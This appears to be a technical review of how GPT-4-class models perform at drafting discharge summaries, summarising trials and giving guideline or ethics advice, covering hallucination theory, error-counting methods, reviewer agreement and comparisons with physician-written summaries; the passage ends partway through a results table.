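# Safety and Reliability of GPT-4-Class Models in General Healthcare: Discharge Notes, Trial Summaries and Ethical Guidance

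## What the models are asked to do, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was the most capable of these models for about a year, until several competitors caught up. None of these companies built its model specifically for medicine, but doctors began to use the models anyway. Three of the uses directly concern patients: drafting the discharge summary that a hospital sends out when a patient leaves, summarizing clinical trial reports, and answering questions about clinical guidelines or medical ethics.

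These uses are now common. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of the US physicians who answered the question had adopted at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians unsure which AI uses their practice offers. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share two years earlier. About 30% used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to summarise patients' charts. These figures are self-reported and cover AI tools of every kind, so they are better evidence of demand for AI in these tasks than of the use of any one model.

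Hospitals have been quick to take up a related product, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. By June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, belonged to a health system that had adopted this software or was installing it, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Patients also ask models questions directly, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

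### How a language model produces text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a language model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it estimates well which words tend to follow which. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process does not check the finished sentence against a medical record or a reference book.

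The method handles patterns well, such as spelling, grammar and facts that many documents repeat, but it is less reliable on isolated facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors.

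Their proof turns writing into sorting. Take any language model and use it as a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two correction terms.

One correction is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are false and one is true. Pretraining tends to keep the other small by making the model's probabilities match the training text well on average. So a model that cannot distinguish the true date from the false ones will often write a false one.

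A later stage of training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to such tests end up with ones that nearly always answer.

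Including the facts in the request helps a model write an accurate summary but doesn't guarantee one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained the word, which has only one. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to add nothing that was missing from the doctor's note, but some of the drafts still contained additions. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) points out that true and false sentences come in the same confident tone, which makes the false ones hard to spot on a busy ward.

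### Which models count as GPT-4-class

A GPT-4-class model is a general-purpose model about as capable as GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o, with no special training for medicine. GPT-4 was the only one for most of its first year. *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) lists four rivals that then appeared within four weeks: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. OpenAI's faster GPT-4 Turbo and the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 are also in this class. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 122, GPT-4o 128 and the best current model 173.

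OpenAI has withdrawn most of its own members of the class. Its notices to developers, in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same list, give these dates:

| Model version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version (March 2023) | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 |
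| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 versions | 14 January 2027 |

By mid-November 2026, the models due to close in October were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI (2026) had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's general menu on 13 February, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Business customers could keep using it in their own customised assistants until 3 April. Hospitals often use these models through Microsoft's cloud service, as Williams and colleagues did. Microsoft scheduled the standard versions of GPT-4o on that service for retirement on 1 October 2026, but versions that a customer had trained further on its own data may run until October 2027. A hospital buying a system today will almost certainly get a newer model than the one in the published study, so each result should be reported with its model and date.

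Newer models are far stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* ranks the original GPT-4 187th of 248 models, and its *GPT-4o (May 2024)* ranks GPT-4o 169th. GPT-4 scored 36% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best score today is 97%. GPT-4 completes about half of software tasks that take a person roughly five minutes, while the current leader completes about half of those that take more than 17 hours. Much of the improvement came with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since the first of them appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that step.

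Health answers have improved too, at least on OpenAI's own tests. On a set of difficult health conversations, OpenAI recorded an inaccuracy rate of 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. GPT-5 is due to be shut down on 11 December 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. These results give good reason to expect better discharge summaries from newer models, but the tests used conversations about health and do not measure how much better the summaries would be.

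### The three tasks

Clinicians who take over a patient's care use the discharge summary to learn what happened in hospital and what they must do next. A doctor writing one by hand searches the electronic health record for test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up plans. About 80% of that record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at a London hospital group. The narrative part of the summary, called the hospital course, has grown longer, more repetitive and less accurate over the years. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* attributes this partly to overworked clinicians who copy old passages without editing them.

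A language model is given a patient's notes and an instruction, and it drafts a discharge summary for a doctor to check and sign. Williams and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which GPT-4 shortened a single emergency department note from about 800 words to about 235. A hospital stay can generate dozens of notes by different authors, and the plan on day five may cancel the plan on day two. The reader is typically a family doctor who did not see the patient in hospital and has little other information about the stay. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within a week, though other differences between the patients may explain part of that gap.

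To summarize a trial, the model condenses a research report of several thousand words into a paragraph or two. The report describes who took part, what each group received, what the researchers measured and what harms they saw. The summary's reader may be a patient or a doctor choosing a treatment, and may never open the original. An error in a discharge summary affects one patient, but a trial summary that wrongly extends a result from middle-aged men to all adults can influence the care of everyone that doctor treats.

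The third task often starts with only a question, such as whether a patient's kidney function calls for a lower dose, or whether doctors may withdraw life support from an unconscious patient who has no relative to speak for them. The model gives advice that a clinician may act on within minutes. Local conventions can lead a general model into error. Artsi and colleagues give the example of "OD", which means "once daily" on a British prescription and "right eye" on a North American one. HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, is reported as a percentage in the United States and in different units in Britain, so a conversion error can put a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

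Testing depends on what the output can be checked against. A tester can compare a discharge or trial summary line by line with the document the model received, but a summary that faithfully repeats an error in that document will pass. To check guideline advice, the tester needs a document from outside the conversation and has to decide which country's guideline applies and which edition.

Ethical questions often have no agreed answer. Artsi and colleagues describe a test of five models on three hard cases, including one about withdrawing life support from a patient who had no one to decide for them. All five models recommended taking that case to a human ethics committee, and none cited the law or hospital policy. A tester can record both facts, but experienced ethicists may disagree about whether the advice was right.

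### Three errors in one discharge summary

Studies of summaries mostly count three kinds of error. An inaccuracy misreports something in the source. A hallucination, which some studies call a confabulation, is a statement that the source does not support. An omission leaves out relevant information from the source. Blood thinners illustrate why such errors matter, because too much can cause serious bleeding and too little lets clots form. *Improving Safe Initiation of Direct Oral Anticoagulant Therapy* explains that the right dose of the newer ones depends on kidney function, age and other medicines. Even without a model involved, about a fifth of prescriptions for these drugs contain at least one error, according to an estimate quoted in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*.

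In an invented example, an 82-year-old woman who weighs 57 kilograms comes into hospital with pneumonia. She takes 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. The pharmacist sees that someone of her age and weight should take half that dose, and the doctors reduce it. They also stop the ibuprofen she takes for a sore knee, because taking it with apixaban makes bleeding more likely. A language model then drafts her discharge summary.

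| Error | Hospital notes | Draft summary | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Apixaban reduced to 2.5 mg twice a day | "Continue apixaban 5 mg twice a day" | Her family doctor renews the double dose and she has a serious bleed |
| Hallucination | No end date for apixaban | "Stop apixaban after three months" | She stops the drug, a clot forms and she has a stroke |
| Omission | Ibuprofen stopped because of the bleeding risk | No mention of ibuprofen | She takes it again at home and bleeds from the stomach |

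Each of these errors would be easy to miss. The 5 mg dose is in the notes, on the admission page, so a doctor who searches for it will find it. Three months is a common length of treatment for a clot in the leg, which makes the invented instruction sound routine. The ibuprofen is missing, so nothing on the page would alert a reader to it. The outcomes in the last column are possibilities, but badly managed blood thinners are dangerous. *Implementation of a standardised annual anticoagulation specialist review in primary care* includes an audit of 201 patients who came into hospital in 2016 with harm linked to these drugs or with dangerously thin blood on warfarin, an older one, and found that one in five died within four weeks.

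Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of errors in GPT-4's drafts. One draft reported a positive result on a bedside test for dizziness when the result was negative. Another added referrals to rheumatology and neurology clinics that the note never mentioned, and a third left out a possible paracetamol overdose.

They classed an error as an inaccuracy if the correct value appeared somewhere in the source, and as a hallucination if it did not. Under this rule, the same sentence can be classed differently depending on the source. If the notes for the invented patient had said "apixaban for life", the instruction to stop after three months would count as an inaccuracy, though the risk to her would be the same. Identifying omissions takes judgement, because a reviewer has to decide which missing details the next doctor needed to know.

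The same terms also apply to trial summaries, where a draft might misstate a death rate, report a benefit the researchers never measured or leave out a side effect. They fit advice less well because there is no supplied source to compare it with. A tester has to check instead whether a recommendation matches the guideline and whether a cited document exists.

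## How errors are defined and counted

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Even studies of the same model differ widely, and they count errors in different units. Williams and colleagues found a hallucination in 42% of the emergency department summaries that GPT-4 drafted. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in GPT-4's notes of family-doctor consultations. If one sentence in a thirty-sentence note is false, Williams's method counts the whole note as faulty, while Asgari's counts one sentence in thirty.

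Some researchers split the text further, into content units, each a single checkable claim. "She takes apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day for atrial fibrillation" contains four claims, covering the drug, dose, frequency and reason. If only the dose is wrong, the error rate is 100% when counted by sentence and 25% when counted by claim. Others count errors per summary, as researchers in San Francisco did in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025).

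A raw total of errors is hard to interpret without the length of the texts, because a model that writes more has more chances to be wrong. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to mark every unsupported or contradicted item in discharge instructions without knowing which model wrote them. The clinicians marked 36 items in GPT-5's instructions and 29 in those of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, but they rated GPT-5's as more relevant.

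### The framework of Asgari and colleagues

Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes software for writing consultation notes, though they declared no competing interests. They took 25 transcripts from a public collection of mock consultations and had GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) write a note from each. They ran 18 experiments this way, changing the prompt or the workflow, and produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences.

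Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two doctors assigned to each note. They looked in the transcript for evidence supporting each sentence in the note and marked the sentence as a hallucination if they found none. They then marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out as an omission. A clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

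Asgari and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into four types:

- fabrications, which have no basis in the transcript (43%)
- negations, which reverse a fact, for example by recording "no allergies" for a patient who reported one (30%)
- contextual errors, which mix unrelated topics (17%)
- causal errors, which give a cause that nobody stated (10%).

Williams and colleagues would class many of the negations as inaccuracies, because the source contains the correct fact. The two groups therefore count different errors as hallucinations and report their rates in different units.

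The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, of which 84 were major, and 1,712 omissions, of which 286 were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that a hallucination is more likely to lead to harm than an omission, since 44% of hallucinations were major, against 17% of omissions. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors in these notes.

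The team then graded the risk of the major errors by combining how often they occurred with how badly they could hurt someone. The scores measure only potential harm because the consultations were mock ones. Few studies analyse the risks to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation in which only one did.

Changing the instructions to GPT-4 had a large effect. Each row below covers 25 notes.

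| Instructions to GPT-4 | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with stricter style rules (experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts first, then write the note (experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fill in fixed data fields, after several revisions (experiment 11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The stricter rules required GPT-4 to record important negative findings, state whether the patient had allergies and keep any quantities. Listing the facts first made every kind of error more common.

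The team compared prompts on the same consultations it used to refine them, so the improvements may not fully carry over to new patients. The samples are also small. Even if none of 25 sampled notes has a major omission, up to 11% of all such notes could have one, at the 95% confidence level.

Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than human performance, but they take the human error rate from an earlier study. In one of their own experiments, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes and fewer omissions. The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over very different set-ups, so it does not represent the error rate of a finished product. Experiment 5 alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and another experiment started from deliberately flawed notes.

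### From sentences to whole notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so a hospital needs to know how many notes contain an error. If a share p of sentences is wrong and errors occur independently, a note of n sentences has no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sentence in a note has a 1.5% chance of containing an error, independent of the other sentences, the chance that a 40-sentence note contains at least one error is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45%. For an 80-sentence note, it is about 70%.

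Errors often cluster, however. A model that misunderstands which drug the doctors stopped may repeat the mistake in the history, the medication list and the plan. A 40-sentence note will still contain 0.6 wrong sentences on average, but fewer notes will be affected:

share of notes with an error = 0.6 ÷ average number of wrong sentences in a faulty note.

If each faulty note has three wrong sentences, 20% of notes are faulty. The share could be as high as 60%, if each faulty note has only one, or as low as 1.5%, if every sentence in the faulty notes is wrong.

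Asgari's notes averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently at 1.47% per sentence, 35% of notes would contain at least one. Many of the errors were in experiment 5, and treating it separately lowers the estimate to 31%. This is much closer to Williams's 42% than the per-sentence rate is, and the remaining gap is unsurprising because the studies used different tasks and definitions.

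Omission rates depend just as much on the denominator. Asgari and colleagues divided omissions by all 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, including small talk, and got 3.45%. The same omissions come to 3.8 per note. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had GPT-5 label 1,808 sentences from the records of 16 hospital stays. It labelled 574 as important and found 279 of those missing from the summaries. The missing sentences make up 15% of all sentences, or 49% of the important ones.

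### When an inference counts as an error

In one sample consultation, a man describes three weeks of burning stomach pain after meals. He has taken ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers, almost every day for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The model's note lists "peptic ulcer disease". A strict checker would count that diagnosis as a hallucination, though many doctors would have written the same.

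In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the hallucination rate depends on what counts as an error. They used a model judge, a language model that checks another model's output, on notes from 100 consultations. When they told the judge to reject anything the transcript did not state explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when they told it to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences and gave it reference material on medical terms and drug names. This was close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

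Some of this difference is uncontroversial. The strict judge had rejected "emesis" as a word for vomiting, and "lisinopril" because the patient used the brand name Zestril. But the more lenient judge also accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it. The doctor never said this, and the next clinician to read the plan would assume that the doctor had decided it.

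The sample note also gives the man a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. Pack-years are years of smoking multiplied by packs per day, so the figure is right only if he smoked about a pack a day, which is plausible but which he didn't say.

Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, which sells documentation software and so benefits from a definition that produces lower rates. They are right that a literal test exaggerates the problem. However, similar averages do not show that the judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims. Asgari and colleagues counted an unstated cause as a hallucination, so a note attributing the man's ulcer to ibuprofen would be an error under their definition but not under Augnito's. Testers could report inferences separately so that each hospital can decide whether to count them as errors.

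### Rating scales and disagreement between reviewers

Error counts are a poor measure of how readable or well organised a summary is, so many studies also ask doctors for ratings. Physicians at NYU Langone Health in New York developed the 4Cs standard, under which a hospital course should be complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation-free. Three senior doctors tested the standard by judging whether each of 24 hospital courses met it. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports their reliability as 0.83 for completeness and conciseness and 0.76 for cohesiveness, where 1 means perfect consistency. The team did not calculate reliability for confabulations because it expected them to be rare. Doctors later used a five-point scale to compare pairs of hospital courses on each of the four qualities. Two doctors gave the same answer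 only 26% to 47% of the time, though they were within one point in 63% to 88% of cases.

The PDSQI-9 is a longer scale designed for summaries written by language models. It covers nine attributes: whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, properly cited and free of stigmatising language, and whether it shows an understanding of the patient's condition. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), whose authors include staff of the records company Epic, describes a test in which seven physicians made 779 evaluations of 200 summaries. Each evaluation took about ten minutes, and the physicians' reliability was 0.867.

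That figure describes the average of several doctors' scores, which is steadier than any one doctor's. If the average of k reviewers has reliability R, a single reviewer has

R ÷ (k − (k − 1)R).

For five reviewers and R = 0.867, this gives 0.57. The scale also distinguished good summaries from bad ones, but the researchers had produced the bad ones by instructing weaker models to make mistakes. Distinguishing between two competent products is harder. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, which used a related scale, five of seven products had median scores of at least 45.5 out of 50. A high total can also hide a dangerous error, since a summary with the wrong dose of apixaban may still be organised, succinct and easy to read.

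Deschepper (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, asked 31 Belgian clinicians to review the same 30 summaries. Overall reliability was high, at 0.945, but the median agreement between two clinicians was only 0.36, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Deschepper attributes part of the gap to easy questions about layout, to which nearly everyone answered yes. Averaging may also explain it. If 0.945 is the reliability of all 31 clinicians' average, the formula above gives 0.36 for a single clinician. Agreement was weakest on the medication section, which also had the most hallucinations.

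Reviewers can agree on most sentences and still disagree about which ones contain hallucinations, because most sentences are correct. In Bedi and colleagues' study, two clinicians checked 228 summary sentences and agreed on 96% of them. One marked 12 hallucinations and the other marked 6, but they had only 4 in common. Using only the first clinician would therefore have given twice the hallucination rate of using only the second.

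### Model judges and the CARE method

The main attraction of model judges is that they save doctors' time, since ten minutes per summary is too long for routine checking. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compares five ways of preparing models to score summaries on the PDSQI-9, and holds back only 40 summaries for the final test. But model judges' verdicts depend on their instructions, as the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% shows, and someone has to decide how doubtful a sentence must look before a doctor should check it.

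CARE, developed at Stanford University and Google DeepMind, sets that threshold using labelled examples. GPT-5 first labels each sentence in a set of example summaries as supported or unsupported. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then judges every sentence five times, and the average becomes a support score between 0 and 1. CARE flags any sentence whose score is at or below the threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers count the example documents in which at least one hallucination would escape unflagged. They take the lowest threshold for which

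(documents with a missed hallucination + 1) ÷ (number of examples + 1) ≤ chosen limit.

With a 15% limit, CARE may miss hallucinations in at most 51 of the 350 examples. If new documents resemble those examples, each has, on average, at most a 15% chance of containing an unflagged hallucination. The guarantee does not cover the share of all hallucinations that CARE misses.

For omissions, CARE shows the reviewer source sentences that seem both important and absent from the summary. The researchers have to set the thresholds for importance and absence together. When they set the importance threshold and then added an untested absence threshold, CARE missed 19% to 50% of omissions on average, well above the 15% limit.

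Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five collections of documents, mostly using summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B. According to GPT-5's labels, CARE stayed within the limit on all five. It flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations.

They also compared CARE's flags with two clinicians' labels on 46 documents. CARE had flagged 73 (88%) of the 83 sentences the clinicians marked as hallucinations, with each clinician's marks counted separately. It missed at least one hallucination in 11% of documents by one clinician's labels and 9% by the other's. On the 15 notes of doctor–patient conversations, those figures were 20% and 27%, both above the limit. CARE also missed 21% of the omissions in these notes by one clinician's labels and 6.7% by the other's. Fifteen notes are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but the guarantee applies to errors as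 GPT-5 labels them, and doctors may label them differently.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also miss the same hallucinations. In the conversation notes, clinicians marked 19 hallucinations that GPT-5 had missed, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of them a perfect support score. The researchers simulated a worst case in which GPT-5's labels left out the hallucinations that GPT-5-mini tended to overlook. In that simulation, the share of discharge summaries with a missed hallucination rose to 27%.

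Long hospital records were the hardest for CARE. To stay within the limit on missed omissions in discharge summaries, it had to show the reviewer an average of 236 of the 359 sentences in the record, or about two-thirds. Even then, it missed at least one important omission in 94% of cases. The limit applies to the average share of omissions missed, so CARE can meet it and still miss several in a long record.

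In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's help. With CARE, either the clinician or the software identified 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians alone, and the reviews took no longer. The 79.0% includes omissions that CARE correctly flagged but the clinician ignored. Clinicians using CARE highlighted 60.3% of omissions themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. They were also about equally likely to edit a hallucinated sentence whether or not CARE flagged it.

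## Discharge summaries compared with those written by doctors

Doctors also make mistakes in discharge summaries, so a model's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. Most researchers make this comparison retrospectively, having a model write new summaries from the records of discharged patients and asking doctors to check them against the notes. The University of California, San Francisco, and Imperial College London have each published a small or preliminary study, followed by a direct comparison with doctors. The doctors' summaries had lower potential-harm scores than the model's in the San Francisco comparison, but higher scores in the London one.

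### GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits

Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 of about 202,000 adult visits to the San Francisco emergency department between 2012 and 2023. All the patients had been sent home rather than admitted. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo each summarised the emergency doctor's note. Two junior emergency doctors independently checked every summary against the note, and a senior doctor settled any disagreement they could not resolve.

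| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |

GPT-4's 100 summaries contained 122 errors. Omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of summaries left out something relevant, such as a cut or a heart murmur. Another 10% left something out of the history of the patient's complaint. Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan, which the next doctor acts on. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that the patient was waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice. That had been the plan at a shift handover, but the doctors had since decided that the patient could safely go home.

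To protect patients' privacy, the university had used software to remove identifying details from the notes. GPT-4 filled the resulting gaps with guesses, which accounted for 15 of the 48 hallucinations. Most of the others were follow-up arrangements and advice that the note did not mention, such as a clinic appointment or a list of symptoms that should prompt the patient to return. When Williams and colleagues excluded both groups, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

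Setting aside the redacted gaps is mostly fair, because a hospital would give the model unredacted notes. But ordinary notes have gaps too. When one emergency note gave no final diagnosis, GPT-4 supplied a likely cause. The invented follow-up is harder to excuse. Williams and colleagues say the advice often suited the patient, but a family doctor who reads about a neurology appointment will assume somebody booked it.

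A senior emergency doctor then scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or inconvenience, 3 temporary harm, 4 permanent harm and 7 death. The average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the emergency stroke team, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucination in a redacted gap, where GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Hallucinations still had the lowest average score of the three kinds of error, at 0.42, because most were harmless.

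Williams and colleagues did not check doctors' summaries of the same visits for errors, so the 33% error-free rate could be better or worse than what emergency doctors achieve. Their study does show where a reviewer should look for errors.

### Two summaries of the same hospital stay

A second San Francisco team, again led by Williams, made that comparison for patients on the wards in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The researchers randomly selected 100 stays of three to six days and had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of each summary from the notes. They compared it with the doctor's original narrative, which was already in the record.

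Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed both versions without knowing which was which. Fourteen worked on hospital wards, and the other eight were primary care or nursing-facility physicians, who normally receive these documents. Two of the ward physicians separately listed the errors in each pair, and another reviewer merged their lists. They checked both versions against the notes instead of assuming the doctor's version was correct.

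| Average per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |

The differences in hallucinations and overall quality could be due to chance. Omissions account for about four-fifths of the gap in errors. The reviewers found the model's summaries more concise (4.01 against 3.70 out of 5) but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13), and as a group they preferred neither. Nursing-facility physicians particularly liked the shorter text, rating it 4.18 for concision against 3.62 for the doctors' version. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice than brevity, because finding them requires searching the notes.

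One explanation for doctors hallucinating as often as the model is that they knew things nobody had written down. If a doctor phones a patient's daughter and records the conversation only in the discharge summary, a reviewer who has only the notes will count it as a hallucination. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* cites earlier research in which 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the patient's record, including up to 11% from the doctor's memory. Some of the doctors' unsupported statements were therefore probably true, which makes a comparison based on the notes somewhat unfair to doctors, though other statements may have been mistakes of memory.

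The study covers a fairly easy part of hospital work. Only 6,189 of about 145,500 stays were eligible, because it excluded patients who died, who moved between specialties or whose notes were too long for the version of GPT-4 available when the team chose its cases. The reviewers could also sometimes have guessed whether a doctor or GPT-4 wrote a summary, since the doctors used more abbreviations and their text had more redacted gaps.

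A Dutch academic hospital got similar results with a tool built into its electronic health record. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians reviewed 292 pairs in April 2025, again without knowing who had written each summary. They rated the model's summaries less complete, more concise and about equally correct. The median total score was the same, at 14 out of 15, but both clinicians reviewing a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, a difference that would matter to a doctor deciding whether to sign. The reviewers rejected nine of the model's summaries outright.

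### Why equal errors added up to more harm

In the San Francisco inpatient study, the average error had nearly the same potential for harm, scoring 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for physicians. But when reviewers scored the potential harm of each summary as a whole, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' averaged 0.36.

The first pair of numbers is an average over errors and the second an average over summaries, and the model made more errors per summary. Suppose one summary leaves out a follow-up blood test, and another leaves out the blood test, a clinic visit and a change of diet. If each omission scores 1, the average error is equally harmful in both summaries, but the second patient has three chances to come to harm. Multiplying the number of errors by their average score gives a rough total for each author:

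model: 2.91 × 1.35 ≈ 3.9

physicians: 1.82 × 1.34 ≈ 2.4

By this estimate, a model summary carried about 60% more potential harm than a doctor's. The reviewers' scores for whole summaries differed more: 0.84 is 2.3 times 0.36. The reviewers judged each summary as a whole instead of adding up its errors, so the two calculations need not agree. They may have thought that several omissions in one document were worse together than apart.

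The model made six of the most serious errors, those scoring 4 or more, and the physicians made five, so most of the model's additional errors were milder. All but one of these eleven serious errors were omissions. One model summary scored 4 or more as a whole, and no physician summary did. These numbers are too small to show whether the model or a physician is more likely to make a dangerous mistake. Both averages are below 1, the score for distress or inconvenience. The researchers also doubt that a gap of half a point matters much in practice, because clinicians interpret the scale's units differently.

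### The two Imperial College London studies

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes Imperial's first study, which focused mainly on writing a good prompt. Four junior doctors chose 52 hospital stays, averaging 15.2 days, of patients they had treated. The team used 43 of these stays to refine its instructions to GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) and kept nine for a final test. The reviewing doctor mainly had to say whether they would sign the summary.

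In the first round, the doctors refused to sign 20 of 43 summaries. The team then removed less useful documents, such as some nursing notes, and revised the prompt, adding four good summaries as examples. In the second round, the doctors refused 7 of 39. Part of this improvement may come from a new answer option, "yes, with minor changes", which the doctors did not have in the first round.

In the final test, the reviewing doctors would have signed three of the nine summaries as they stood and five with minor changes, and would have refused to sign one. They judged the plan accurate in only seven, so a summary they were willing to sign could still contain errors. With so few cases, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. The doctors had also helped to write the prompt, only one of them reviewed each case, and there were no doctor-written summaries for comparison.

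The study identifies several reasons why GPT-4's drafts go wrong. Doctors rarely record that they have finished a task, so GPT-4 had to guess which tasks were still outstanding. Specialist teams, such as kidney and heart teams, sometimes left conflicting plans that GPT-4 struggled to combine. Removing dates to protect privacy made it harder to put events in order. For three of the nine test cases, the reviewing doctor said they would have had to ask the team that treated the patient, because the notes did not contain enough information. A better model would not be able to fill in decisions missing from the notes.

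Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published the second, much larger study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, in JAMA Network Open in November 2026. It covers 1,294 stays at the same group of hospitals. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, wrote the summaries for about half of the stays. For the rest, the researchers used the doctor's original summary. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged them without knowing which ones GPT-4o mini had written. The approval rates below come from Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, and the harm scores come from Yesil's *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (2026).

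| Reviewers' verdict | GPT-4o mini | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Would approve with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
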